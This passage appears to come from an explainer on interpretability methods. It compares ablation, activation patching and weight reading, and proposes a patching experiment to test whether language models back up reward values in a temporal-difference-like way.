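Ablation tests whether the network depends on a component, but the network may fail because the change disrupts it generally, or keep working because another component compensates. The ablation may also come too late, as in the mazes, where blocking attention from the query to intermediate states did no harm because earlier layers had already passed on those states' information. Deleting the states' records from the prompt would be a different test.

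A good comparison helps show whether removing part of a model impairs a specific ability or disrupts the model generally. When Gray removed one attention head, accuracy on a held-out pair of operations fell from 69% to 47%, but accuracy on familiar pairs fell by only 1.7 points. The experiment that suppressed TD-like features in Llama had no comparison this close. Switching off the second layer of the XOR network reduced its accuracy to 0%, but this is much less informative, since most two-layer networks would fail without their last layer.

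Activation patching copies activations from one prompt into the processing of another. Researchers can predict a specific new answer that the patch should cause and that general damage to the network is unlikely to produce by accident. But patching too much at once proves little. Gray corrupted the neighbouring cells, which cut accuracy to about 6%, then restored it to 98.6% by patching in the clean input embeddings. This patch does little more than undo the corruption. Even a narrow patch shows only that the information passes through the patched location, and the network may have computed it earlier.

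Reading a network's weights can establish what it does on every prompt, as the match with TD did approximately for small linear networks. This is much harder in large networks, and readers can mistake a compact description of a network's output for a description of its mechanism. Gray fitted the XOR network's output with an eight-coefficient polynomial, which can fit any rule exactly because there are only eight input patterns. The fit confirms that the network computes XOR but doesn't show how, and Gray doesn't claim that it does.

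### Swapping a link inside the network

Patching can also show when a network combines its records. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested this in 11 open models with up to about 70 billion parameters. In one prompt, Alice has a daughter Beth, and Beth has a daughter Carol. Another prompt changed only the first link, making Beth Alice's mother. The researchers copied the activations for the second statement from the altered prompt into the original one, then asked how Carol and Alice were related.

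The copied activations should make Carol Alice's sister if the model had worked out Carol's place in the family while reading, but she should remain Alice's granddaughter if it stored the links separately and combined them when asked. Across models and kinds of relation, the answers mostly matched the second prediction. They shifted towards the first in some conditions, particularly with family trees, so the models sometimes combined links in advance.

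The same method could test for value propagation. The two-episode prompt would start with episode 2, because in most language models a record can draw only on what came before it. A second version of the prompt would make the goal worth 2. A network that backs up average values should output 0.45 for the first version and 0.9 for the second. The experimenter would then copy the activations for the step from s1 to s2 from the second version into the first. If the network had already written the value into that record, its output should rise towards 0.9. If it combines the records only when it reaches the query, its output should stay at 0.45. A network that retrieves only what happened after s1 would output 0 for both versions, so there would be no difference to transfer.

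Repeating the copy at each layer would test temporal-difference (TD) learning more sharply. If the model uses TD, moving the reward one step further away should make it appear in the record one layer later. Qin and colleagues' prompts contained relations but no rewards, and nobody seems to have published the equivalent experiment with values.
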